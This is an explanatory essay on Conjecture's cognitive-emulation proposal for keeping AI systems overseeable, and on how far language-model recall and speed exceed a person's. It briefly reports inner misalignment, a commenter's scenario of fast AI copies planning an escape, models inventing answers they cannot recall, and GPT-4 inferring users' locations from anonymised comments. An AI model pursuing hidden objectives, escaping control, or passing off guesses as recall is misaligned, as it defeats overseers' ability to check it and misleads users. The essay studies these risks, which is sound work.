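# Can an AI reasoning step count as human-like when its knowledge and speed are superhuman?

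## Why cognitive emulation depends on human-like reasoning steps

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is a proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence safer by building it to solve problems the way people do. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published it in February 2023. A CoEm would be a software system with many parts, in which people could follow each piece of reasoning and know roughly the limits of the system's abilities in advance. Most leading developers instead train one large model to be as capable as possible and find out afterwards what it can do.

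Some of those parts would be language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which are odd stand-ins for human reasoners. A language model has taken in more text than any person has ever read, and it can write in seconds what would take a person hours. The proposal raises the question of whether a reasoning step carried out with that knowledge and speed still counts as human-like, but doesn't fully settle it.

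### What happens when a model answers

Language models work on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, a computer does a forward pass: it runs the text so far through the model's layers, which are successive rounds of arithmetic with billions of stored numbers called weights. The pass yields a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A 300-word reply is about 400 tokens, so it takes about 400 forward passes.

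A model call is one request to a model and the full reply. People can read both, but they can't interpret most of the arithmetic in between. Facts the model learned in training are stored somewhere in its weights, and researchers call these facts parametric knowledge. They let a model name the capital of Mongolia without looking it up.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then answer 408. Each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so the model can use these intermediate results to work out the answer.

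A reasoning step is the part of a larger system's work that a single model call does. Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap from December 2024, gives a very small example in which one line of code prompts a model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer in a variable for the program to use. Real steps are bigger, but they also take in readable text and produce readable text.

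Developers do not write a model's weights. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs score well, and a model can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose developers train a model to reach the cheese in a maze, and in every training maze the cheese is in the top right corner. The model may learn to head for the corner, which earns a perfect score until someone moves the cheese. Researchers call it inner misalignment when a trained model pursues an objective other than the one its developers trained it for. The mistake does little harm in a maze, but it might do more in a very capable model whose objective nobody can read off the weights. This is one reason Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) rejects systems that learn their whole behaviour, from input to action, in a single opaque training process.

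### The proposal of February 2023

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* is short and deliberately gives little technical detail, because the company did not want to help rivals it saw as racing towards more powerful AI. Several commenters fairly complained that it described what a safe system should be like but not how to build one, though the description is still specific enough to debate.

Conjecture's stated goal for cognitive emulation was a system whose abilities people can predict and limit. It did not promise to give the system good values, which it considered a much harder problem. Its slogan was that an AI should be good at chess for the same reasons that people are.

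Conjecture wanted "logical" emulation, in which the system's outputs match what a human mind would logically do with the same problem. This differs from copying a brain. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain, which is as opaque as the original, so anyone who trusts an em does so because they trust the person and the scanning. In logical emulation, neural networks or ordinary code could do the underlying computation, but the human-level description must not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, where a programmer who wants to skip the usual memory checks has to mark that stretch of code "unsafe", so others know where to look for problems.

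Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing why. Most of modern machine learning falls under it, and the company conceded that a lot of human intuition does too. A CoEm would also contain some Magic, but Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it is and why it is there.

With less Magic, developers should be able to bound what the system can do. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, kept discovering new abilities long after its release. Conjecture wanted developers to know a system's abilities beforehand and to keep them within the human range. It chose that range because people have thousands of years' experience of where human thinking works tolerably and how it goes wrong, and because laws and workplaces are built around roughly human abilities. The proposal explicitly denies that people are inherently safe. A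 CoEm should therefore fail in human ways, and it should be able to replace a person in any scheme without much changing how the scheme behaves.

Conjecture never wrote the safety argument out premise by premise, but its texts support a reconstruction along these lines:

1. People know from long experience what human reasoning can do, how it tends to fail, and how to organise work and law around it.
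2. Developers can build a capable system out of reasoning steps of a kind that people could take themselves. **(Superhuman recall and speed put this premise in doubt.)**
3. A system built from such steps, with little Magic and a record of where it sits, stays within the human range and fails in human ways.
4. People can check, limit and direct a system that stays within the human range.

People can therefore get useful work out of such a system, including AI safety research, without the sudden jumps in ability or hidden objectives that make black-box models dangerous.

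The rest of the argument depends on premise 2. If a language model performs the step, it uses a store of facts that no person has and works faster than any person could. If that makes the step a different kind of thing from human reasoning, then the long experience in premise 1 is experience of something else, and premises 3 and 4 lose their support.

In its July 2023 introduction, Conjecture wrote that language models use a logic "entirely different from how humans think". In the same document, it planned to build CoEm systems with language models as components, though sparingly, and with models trained for specific, predictable tasks. These positions are compatible only if the system's human-likeness comes from keeping each task small and from how the tasks fit together, rather than from the models. It therefore matters a great deal how much a model can do within one small task.

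The third premise has a weakness of its own, since a system could consist entirely of human-like steps and still be superhuman in total. One commenter under Conjecture's post pointed out that CoEms might run at high speed and in many copies, and so form a "civilization" with the equivalent of thousands of years to plan its escape. (The same commenter still thought this less likely to end in human extinction, provided the copies kept something like human values.)

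Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not rule out misuse. Conjecture described the change as a shift from misalignment risk to misuse risk, because the system does what its user wants and the user may want something terrible.

### "No smarter than a human"

Readers noticed the problem with speed almost at once. In March 2023, three of them posted *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, which consisted mostly of requests for missing detail. A commenter asked whether an AI whose job includes writing would still be within the range of human capabilities if it wrote long texts in seconds, around the clock. Someone replying on Conjecture's behalf promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and somebody later asked whether it was still coming.

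The closest thing to an answer came in a June 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, in which Spencer Greenberg questioned Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder and chief executive at the time. Leahy summed up cognitive emulation as building systems that are as smart as humans but no smarter, and that solve problems the way humans do. Greenberg replied that he did not understand the first half, because existing AI was already superhuman in particular ways. He gave the examples of Deep Blue, a computer that had been superhuman at chess, and ChatGPT, which had read more than any human ever has.

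Leahy immediately conceded that "no smarter than a human" was perhaps a bad way to put it, since it depends on what one means by intelligence. He said "solves problems the way humans solve them" was better. He also expected a CoEm to be superhuman in some respects, for example because it would not sleep or have emotional problems.

This changes the proposal from a limit on how capable the system may be to a condition on how it reasons, and it makes some superhuman traits acceptable. But Greenberg's example was reading, while Leahy's were sleep and emotions. It is easy to imagine a colleague who never sleeps as an ordinary thinker with more hours in the day. It is less obvious that a colleague who remembers a large part of everything ever written would also be an ordinary thinker, and Leahy did not address this.

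Earlier in the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy explained why advanced AI is dangerous by imagining a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that had read every book and reasoned ten times as fast as a person. There he counted recall and speed as part of the threat. He also made the copies merciless and told them to maximise money, whereas he described a CoEm as having no aims of its own, so the example does not flatly contradict his account of CoEms. It does suggest that he did not regard such recall or speed as harmless in general.

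Leahy argued that human science works in steps that people can teach to one another. No single person understands a whole computer, but an unbroken chain of human reasoning leads to it, and no step in that chain is superhuman. As an example of alien reasoning, he imagined a species whose children inherit all their parents' memories. He thought such creatures could make leaps of logic that would make no sense to people and that nobody could teach, and he expected neural networks to learn similar leaps by default. Inherited memory is also a fair description of what a language model gets from its training text. By Leahy's own example, then, broad recall may be what turns a teachable step into an alien one.

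Greenberg's second objection was that scientists themselves make intuitive leaps and supply the reasons later, when they have to convince others. Leahy largely agreed. Intuition is horribly complicated, he said, and reproducing it cleanly might take fifty years of research, but language models already capture most of what a CoEm would need from it. Communication between thinkers has to be simple, because people must put their intuitions into words, can hold only about seven things in mind at once and need paper for long calculations. So the system would produce a readable trace of how it reached its result, while the intuition inside each step stayed opaque. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the Magic in the steps performed by the language model, with all its recall and speed.

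Leahy did keep one limit on what a CoEm can achieve, which is that it should not be able to invent a technology that von Neumann could not have invented. The system was supposed to give its user the equivalent of many more minds of human ability rather than one mind a thousand times smarter, so part of "no smarter than a human" survived. How strict this limit is depends on the knowledge and time we imagine von Neumann having, since he might have invented quite a lot with a perfect memory of every journal and ten thousand years to work.

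### Instructions for an intern

Conjecture's December 2024 roadmap has a more practical standard. It defines "cognitive software" as whatever one could write on a sheet of paper, hand to an intern and expect the intern to do reasonably well, but could not yet write as ordinary code. Conjecture offered this as a definition, but it works well enough as a test of a single reasoning step. Summarising a complaint and noting what the customer wants would pass, while designing a new antibiotic would not.

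The intern test is concrete, but it doesn't settle whether a step is human-like when its speed or knowledge is superhuman. It has no time limit, so a summary passes whether it takes two seconds or an hour. It is also unclear what the intern may know. Suppose the instruction is to list every drug that interacts badly with a given medicine. An intern could do this in a morning with a good reference book, but couldn't start without one.

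The rest of the roadmap suggests that Conjecture did not object to stored facts or speed as such. It wanted to be able to build chosen facts into a model and to run some tasks quickly, without going through "the equivalent of 17 post-its". Its complaint was that nobody knows what an ordinary pretrained model already contains.

Cognitive emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases, after better infrastructure, a new programming language and two kinds of scaling. Conjecture reported that it had already done a fair amount of work on cognitive emulation, but deferred its account of what human cognition is. In March 2026, fifteen months after the roadmap, Leahy announced that the company was winding down. He was its chief executive until that year, according to Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence*, and he now directs the US work of ControlAI, which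 campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligent AI. Conjecture had credited the research organisation Ought, the researcher Paul Christiano and others with similar ideas, and anyone who splits work into small model calls so that people can follow it faces the same question about reasoning steps.

### Four readings of "human-comparable"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "human-like", which can mean at least four different things when applied to a reasoning step. Suppose a system asks a model whether a clause in a lease breaks the local tenancy law. The model answers correctly from memory in five seconds and gives a sensible reason. A tenancy lawyer would look up the statute and take half an hour.

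- **Same method.** The step reaches its answer by the kind of inference a person would use. The lawyer compares the clause with the rule and sees a conflict. Perhaps the model did that too, or perhaps it matched the clause to a thousand similar ones, and the reply alone does not settle which.
- **Same knowledge.** The step uses only what a person doing the job would know. It matters here whether the person may use a library, and whether one counts everything the model has stored or only the facts this step draws on. One statute is well within a lawyer's reach. But the same model could take a question about Danish fishing quotas next, and the lawyer probably could not.
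- **Same time.** The step takes about as long as a person would need. Five seconds fails.
- **Same result.** A person could have produced the output, given enough time. The lease opinion passes easily. This reading gets loose at the top end, because nobody knows what people could achieve in unlimited time. A commenter on the 2023 proposal observed that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it.

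Conjecture's texts differ in which of these they require. The February 2023 proposal requires the same method ("for the same reasons") and, through its bounded capabilities, something like the same result. In his answer to Greenberg, Leahy focuses nearly entirely on method, with the von Neumann ceiling as the remaining limit on results. The intern definition is mainly about results and sets no condition on method. None of the texts requires the AI to take the same time as a human, and all are vague about knowledge.

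A critic who insists on human timing can therefore reject premise 2 without an experiment, but Conjecture did not claim that version of the premise. The premise is worth defending if "human-like" refers to a step's method or result. On those readings, it fails only if superhuman recall or speed changes how a step reaches its answer, or lets one step produce more than a person could. Whether either happens depends a good deal on how far the system's recall and speed exceed a person's.

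## How much more a model can recall than a person

Spencer Greenberg remarked that ChatGPT had read more than any human ever has. Someone who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute reads about 330 million words in 60 years. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and then hundreds of billions in longer passages. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 27 trillion words, or about 80,000 times what that person would read in 60 years.

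The ratio is rough because three quarters of a word per token is a rule of thumb for English prose, while Qwen3's training text spans 119 languages and dialects and includes code. The ratio also leaves out the great deal that people learn by talking and looking around. Newer models don't always train on more text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens for a model whose data runs to March 2026, which is still around 30,000 lifetimes of reading.

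A model does not retain most of the wording of the text it trains on, though. How much it can recall depends on what training stores in its weights.

### How a fact gets into the weights and out again

During training, a program has the model score the possible next tokens in a text. It then shifts the weights very slightly so that the token that came next would have scored higher. If many documents mention that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, these small shifts add up until the model gives that name a high score after almost any phrase that it correctly completes. The model can memorise some passages word for word, but it has no library of documents to consult.

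The model retrieves the fact during the forward pass, in response to a prompt. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) summarises earlier research that treats a model's feed-forward layers, one of the main types of layer, as a memory of keys and values. The numbers that represent the prompt match some stored patterns (the keys) more strongly than others, and each match adds its associated content (the value) to the running calculation. A question about Mongolia's capital therefore raises the score of "Ulaanbaatar". This account can't be complete, because Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that models without any feed-forward layers could store nearly as much, given enough training.

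A person can often learn a friend's birthday after hearing it once or twice, but a model needs much more repetition. In one set of experiments, a model had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times, in varied wordings, to store as many facts as it could hold. After 100 repetitions it stored about half as much. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the number of useful facts it could store after 100 repetitions fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text cut that loss to a factor of two.

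### Comparing the two memories in bits

Researchers measure both human and model memory in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a fact takes more bits the more possibilities it rules out. Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies for up to 20 million people, with birth dates drawn from 67,200 possible days, so each date took about 16 bits. A university picked from a list of 300 took about eight.

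Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated the least information a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. The minimum was about 2 bits per parameter, or weight, across a wide range of model sizes. The models could also use this knowledge to answer questions, not just recite the biographies. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

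Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and measured how much more compactly they could encode the strings with the model's help. Models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. The figure depends on what a model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

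The usual estimate of how much a person can remember comes from 1986 work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, described in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988). Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted, and a comparison with people who had never seen the material helped correct for lucky guesses. He calculated that people retained about two bits for each second they spent on the material, whatever its type. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, a figure Merkle considered accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

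*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates an adult's knowledge of English at 12.5 million bits, about one per cent of Landauer's total. A survey by Zheng and Meister, discussed in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), found that people take in or act on task-relevant information at only about 10 bits a second, in activities as different as typing and perception. A person who stored information at that rate for a whole lifetime would accumulate about five times Landauer's total.

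On these numbers, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold perhaps 14 times what a person remembers, and the uncertainty in Landauer's estimate alone could nearly account for that difference. The largest model with published weights in Bojie Li's study has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold 3.2 trillion bits, around 3,000 times the human figure. That is still a much smaller gap than the 80,000 lifetimes of reading would suggest.

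I would be wrong to treat even this as a like-for-like ratio.

Landauer's billion bits for a person would be enough to memorise the birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers of about 20 million strangers from Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which nobody could do. His count includes faint recognition of pictures and tunes and leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, whereas the model's count comes from precise recall after heavy repetition.

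The human figure also measures what people do retain, while the model figure is the most a model could hold. Landauer (1988) made this distinction in the title of *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Capacity estimates based on the brain's hardware assume 10 trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, storing a few bits each. On that basis the brain would hold more than even the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, though Merkle pointed out that nobody knows how many of those synapses contribute to memory.

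### What models know today

Tests of actual knowledge avoid the problem of units. Bojie Li asked models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and found that each tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by a similar number of percentage points. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per parameter has improved quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise reports that the larger of two sibling models scored much higher on knowledge tests.

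A model's recall is far broader than any person's, but almost everyone knows things about their own workplace and family that no model can recall. For example, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, which the scientist's colleagues could do easily.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced very hard academic questions from a broad range of subjects, and the leading models of the time had low accuracy on them. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% overall. On the knowledge half, which is the better test of recall, it scored 58% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Both scored 78% on reasoning. A specialist might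 do well on the questions in one field, but probably no one could answer half of the knowledge questions across all fields.

Those models had no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so they could not look anything up. A score earned with a search tool is much weaker evidence of what a model's weights hold. Even without tools, a model can reason in writing before it answers, so these scores do not show what it can recall in a single forward pass.

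### Guessing when the fact is missing

Another test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions from many fields, also without tools, and tracks whether a model guesses or declines when it doesn't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the best accuracy in the first results, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong, and declined only about 12. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 right, but about 22 wrong.

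A year later, the leading models differ greatly. The rates below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for November, on an updated set of 3,000 questions.

| Model | Date of report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | October 2026 | 11% |
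| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 59% |

Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, after Claude Fable 5.2, but still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. The low rates for Google's two models suggest that storing facts in weights does not have to lead to frequent guessing.

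Bojie Li gives an example of how a model's guess can look like recall. For years Li had been asking new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed, but the challenge names in it were made up. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest. Someone who had never seen the official list would have struggled to tell the two answers apart.

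People bluff and misremember too, and AA-Omniscience includes no human rate for comparison. Still, a person asked for the challenge titles of an obscure contest would usually notice that they couldn't recall any, and most people who knew only that the contest existed wouldn't go on to guess.

### Facts that work in one direction

Suppose a model learns from its training text that Mira Holt composed the opera *Saltmarsh* (both invented here), and the text always gives the composer's name first. The model correctly answers what Mira Holt composed, but it may be unable to answer who composed *Saltmarsh*. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023 and summarized it by saying that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

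*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand is a little misleading. Every robin is a bird, but a model is right not to conclude that every bird is a robin. The failure concerns relations with a valid inverse, such as "composed" and "was composed by".

The cause seems to be the order of the training text. Learning to predict each token from the ones before it trains a model to go from Holt to *Saltmarsh*, but not back. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts alone leaves the block of weights needed for the reverse question at zero. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models understood inverse relations, and that training on both orders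 made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

Developers can now reduce the curse by adding reversed examples to the training data, and it is weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) questions whether two-way training produces real generalisation, and a model might just store the fact twice. Famous facts probably appear in both orders anyway, so rare ones would be the most affected. The curse also applies only to stored facts. A model that has the sentence about Holt in its prompt can answer either question.

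People also recall some things more easily in one order than in reverse. For example, few can recite the alphabet backwards as fast as forwards. But someone who could tell you what Holt composed would rarely struggle to say who composed *Saltmarsh*.

### Amount and kind

A model can recall far more facts than a person, but that alone seems to be a difference in amount rather than kind. People wrote most of what a model has stored, and a person with a good library and enough time could find nearly any one of those facts. A tenancy lawyer who looks up a statute gets the same rule that the model recalled. This holds for single facts, but it may not hold for a step that chains several recalled facts together.

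The failures are harder to explain as a difference in how much the model recalls, because they violate assumptions people routinely make about each other. We tend to assume that a colleague who gives precise details has some basis for them, and that a colleague who knows a fact can answer questions about it in either direction. Premise 1 of the argument for cognitive emulation relies on such experience. A supervisor who judged a model's recall this way would trust some invented answers and would wrongly assume that a model that answered one question correctly could also answer its reverse.

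Developers may be able to train away these differences of kind, since guessing rates already range from 4% to 59% and two-way training largely removes reversal failures. A system can also avoid much of the trouble by putting the relevant facts in the prompt, where people can see them. Bojie Li cites earlier work in which looking facts up succeeded in cases where a model's own memory of less popular facts failed.

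## What broad recall does inside a single step

Most useful steps combine several facts. Broad recall can shrink such a step, because a model that remembers the answer to the whole problem has nothing left to work out, but it can also enlarge the step, because the answer may depend on recalled facts that appear in neither the input nor the output.

People also recall answers instead of working them out, and rely on knowledge they don't state. A child who knows the times tables by heart doesn't multiply anything when a teacher asks for 7 times 8. A doctor who glances at a rash and diagnoses measles draws on years of knowledge that the patient can't see. But the child does this with small numbers and the doctor with illnesses, while a model can do either in almost any subject.

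### When the model remembers the answer

Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, so the model has probably seen her name near "United States" many times, and it could give the right answer from that association alone.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) call this a shortcut in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test allowed one. High scores on such tests are therefore hard to interpret, though the models may not have taken the shortcuts.

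For their own test, Yang and colleagues left out every question whose starting name and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The documents stood in for the training text of commercial models, which most companies keep private. They put the remaining 7,232 questions to 41 models and counted only the cases where a model knew both of the facts it had to combine. When the unstated link between the facts was a country, as in a question asking for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, the best models answered about 80% correctly. When the link was a year, as in the Johansson question, the figure was only about 5%. Models that wrote out the intermediate answer did much better, and about equally well with every kind of link.

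People remember answers too, but a remembered answer doesn't change when the facts behind it do. Suppose a model has memorised who leads the party that governs a certain city, and a developer then edits its weights to correct which party that is. A model that works the answer out will now name the new party's leader, while a model that memorised the answer may keep naming the old one. Yang and colleagues raise this as a problem for anyone trying to correct facts in a model. It also makes it harder to know what a step does, because a single correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

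### Chaining facts inside one answer

The opposite effect is easiest to see in a trivia question. On what day of the month was the person born who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum? Lanthanum's atomic number is 57, so the year is 1957. Albert Camus won that year, and he was born on 7 November 1913, so the answer is 7.

Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop, so this question has three. If a model replies "7" without first writing down 57, 1957 or Camus, it has done latent multi-hop reasoning, unless it found a shortcut.

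In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts, each in a separate document. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Because the facts were invented and no training text gave the answer, a model couldn't have remembered it and could get it only by combining the two facts. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They did well on the combined question when they could write out the middle step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

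A further experiment in the same paper, however, found that models can join facts internally. This time only the first fact was invented, for example that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala. The second, that Martin Odersky created Scala, was real, and the model already knew it from its original training. A small model, Llama 3 8B, now got about 20% of the combined questions right without writing out any reasoning. No shortcut could explain this, since the fictional people appeared nowhere in its original training text.

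Part of the difficulty may come from the order of a model's layers, since a forward pass goes through them only once. To answer the lanthanum question, the model has to find the number 57 before it reaches the layers that hold the facts about Nobel winners. Balesni and colleagues tested this by forcing models to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but it didn't help. They suspect that when a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, its internal version of Hay may be no use for looking up where Hay was born. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models joined two facts reliably when the second stayed within what they had trained on, but failed when it didn't, even though they knew both facts.

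Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used real facts instead, because models seem to handle invented ones unusually badly. The lanthanum question comes from this test. To make shortcuts unlikely, Greenblatt linked largely unrelated facts, such as atomic numbers and birthdays, and chose question types where always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The model had to answer immediately, and a reply with any other words before the answer was marked wrong. As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained ones when it could reason in writing.

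Greenblatt also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. These carry no information, but the model does some computation for every token it reads, and the stronger models evidently used the extra computation.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |

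GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones correctly. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. A four-hop version of the lanthanum question would also require naming the element with atomic number 7 (nitrogen). The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the rest because Google offers no way to switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt had to discourage reasoning through the prompt, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the results.

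Models seem to find it easier to connect facts than to recall them one after another. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Models also do well when they can recall facts in parallel. In January 2023, AI researcher Leo Gao guessed that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing anything down. As a test, he proposed adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

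Models learn to join facts in sequence late in training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu reported in November 2026 that only the study's largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, correctly answered about half of a set of two-hop questions about birth years. Most of the others scored close to chance. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when the question came with 500 tokens of background text.

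OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed the four-hop barrier. In informal tests in 2026, it answered some newly invented questions of four or five hops with no written reasoning, though it failed others that a person who knew the facts could have answered in a couple of minutes. Astra reportedly runs text through some of its layers more than once, which gives it another chance to look up facts stored in those layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes this kind of looping as a remedy for failed two-hop reasoning.

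### A city from a traffic manoeuvre

Few real tasks resemble the lanthanum question, but many involve noticing something in a text and knowing what it implies. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because the city is particularly known for hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane.

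Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments in total, and asked nine models to infer up to eight attributes of each writer, such as location, income, age and sex. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the attributes. One of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%.

No person could have matched GPT-4's speed. Two of the researchers spent a combined 112 hours or so labelling the profiles by hand, which would have cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. The 240-fold difference in time is partly due to GPT-4 working on eight profiles at once. It took at most 20 seconds per profile, while a person needed 13 minutes on average, so it was about 40 times faster on a single step.

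In this study, GPT-4 could match people's accuracy but not exceed it, because the researchers' own labels counted as the correct answers. The comparison also favoured people, who could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases, while GPT-4 had only the text. The researchers needed the name of the forum (r/Houston, say) for 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 got many of these right without it.

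GPT-4's results on the hard cases hint at how much it relied on recall. The researchers rated how difficult each attribute was to infer, from 1 to 5. Level 3 required more reasoning, while level 4 often required people to search the web, for example to find out where a certain local drink is popular. GPT-4 scored 77.9% at level 3 and 84.2% at level 4. Level 4 had only about 60 labels, so the difference could be due to chance, but the harder look-ups clearly didn't hinder GPT-4 the way they hindered people.

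This kind of recall also makes it hard to control a step by controlling its input. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed every place name it could detect. GPT-4 still got the writer's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Readers are poor at spotting the clues that remain. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and they did only a little better than chance.

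### Number theory in a geometry problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that in a suitably scaled square grid, the number of these pairs grows like n raised to a power just above 1, and that power falls towards 1 as n increases. He conjectured that the same is true of even the best arrangements. The model produced arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this amount can be 0.014.

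The key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, which connects to the problem through Erdős's grid. Each point of the grid corresponds to a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of minus one. Like ordinary whole numbers, these factor into primes, and a number that factors in many ways produces many equal distances. Erdős got more of these by using more and more primes. The model kept the set of primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems instead. To show that suitable systems exist, it used results on infinite class field towers, which were well known to number theorists but unfamiliar to most geometers.

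Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the proof and wrote down what they thought of it, which makes it an unusually well-documented case. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), one of them, Thomas Bloom, lists what a person would have needed to find the proof. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think it worth extending the grid to other number systems, and know enough class field theory to complete the proof. Only the last of these is about knowledge. Timothy Gowers credits the model with an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics but adds that it doesn't have to ration its time as people do. According to an article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), mathematicians had already written about the ideas the model used. The article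 identifies the crucial factor as the model's assumption that Erdős was wrong and its willingness to put in the effort.

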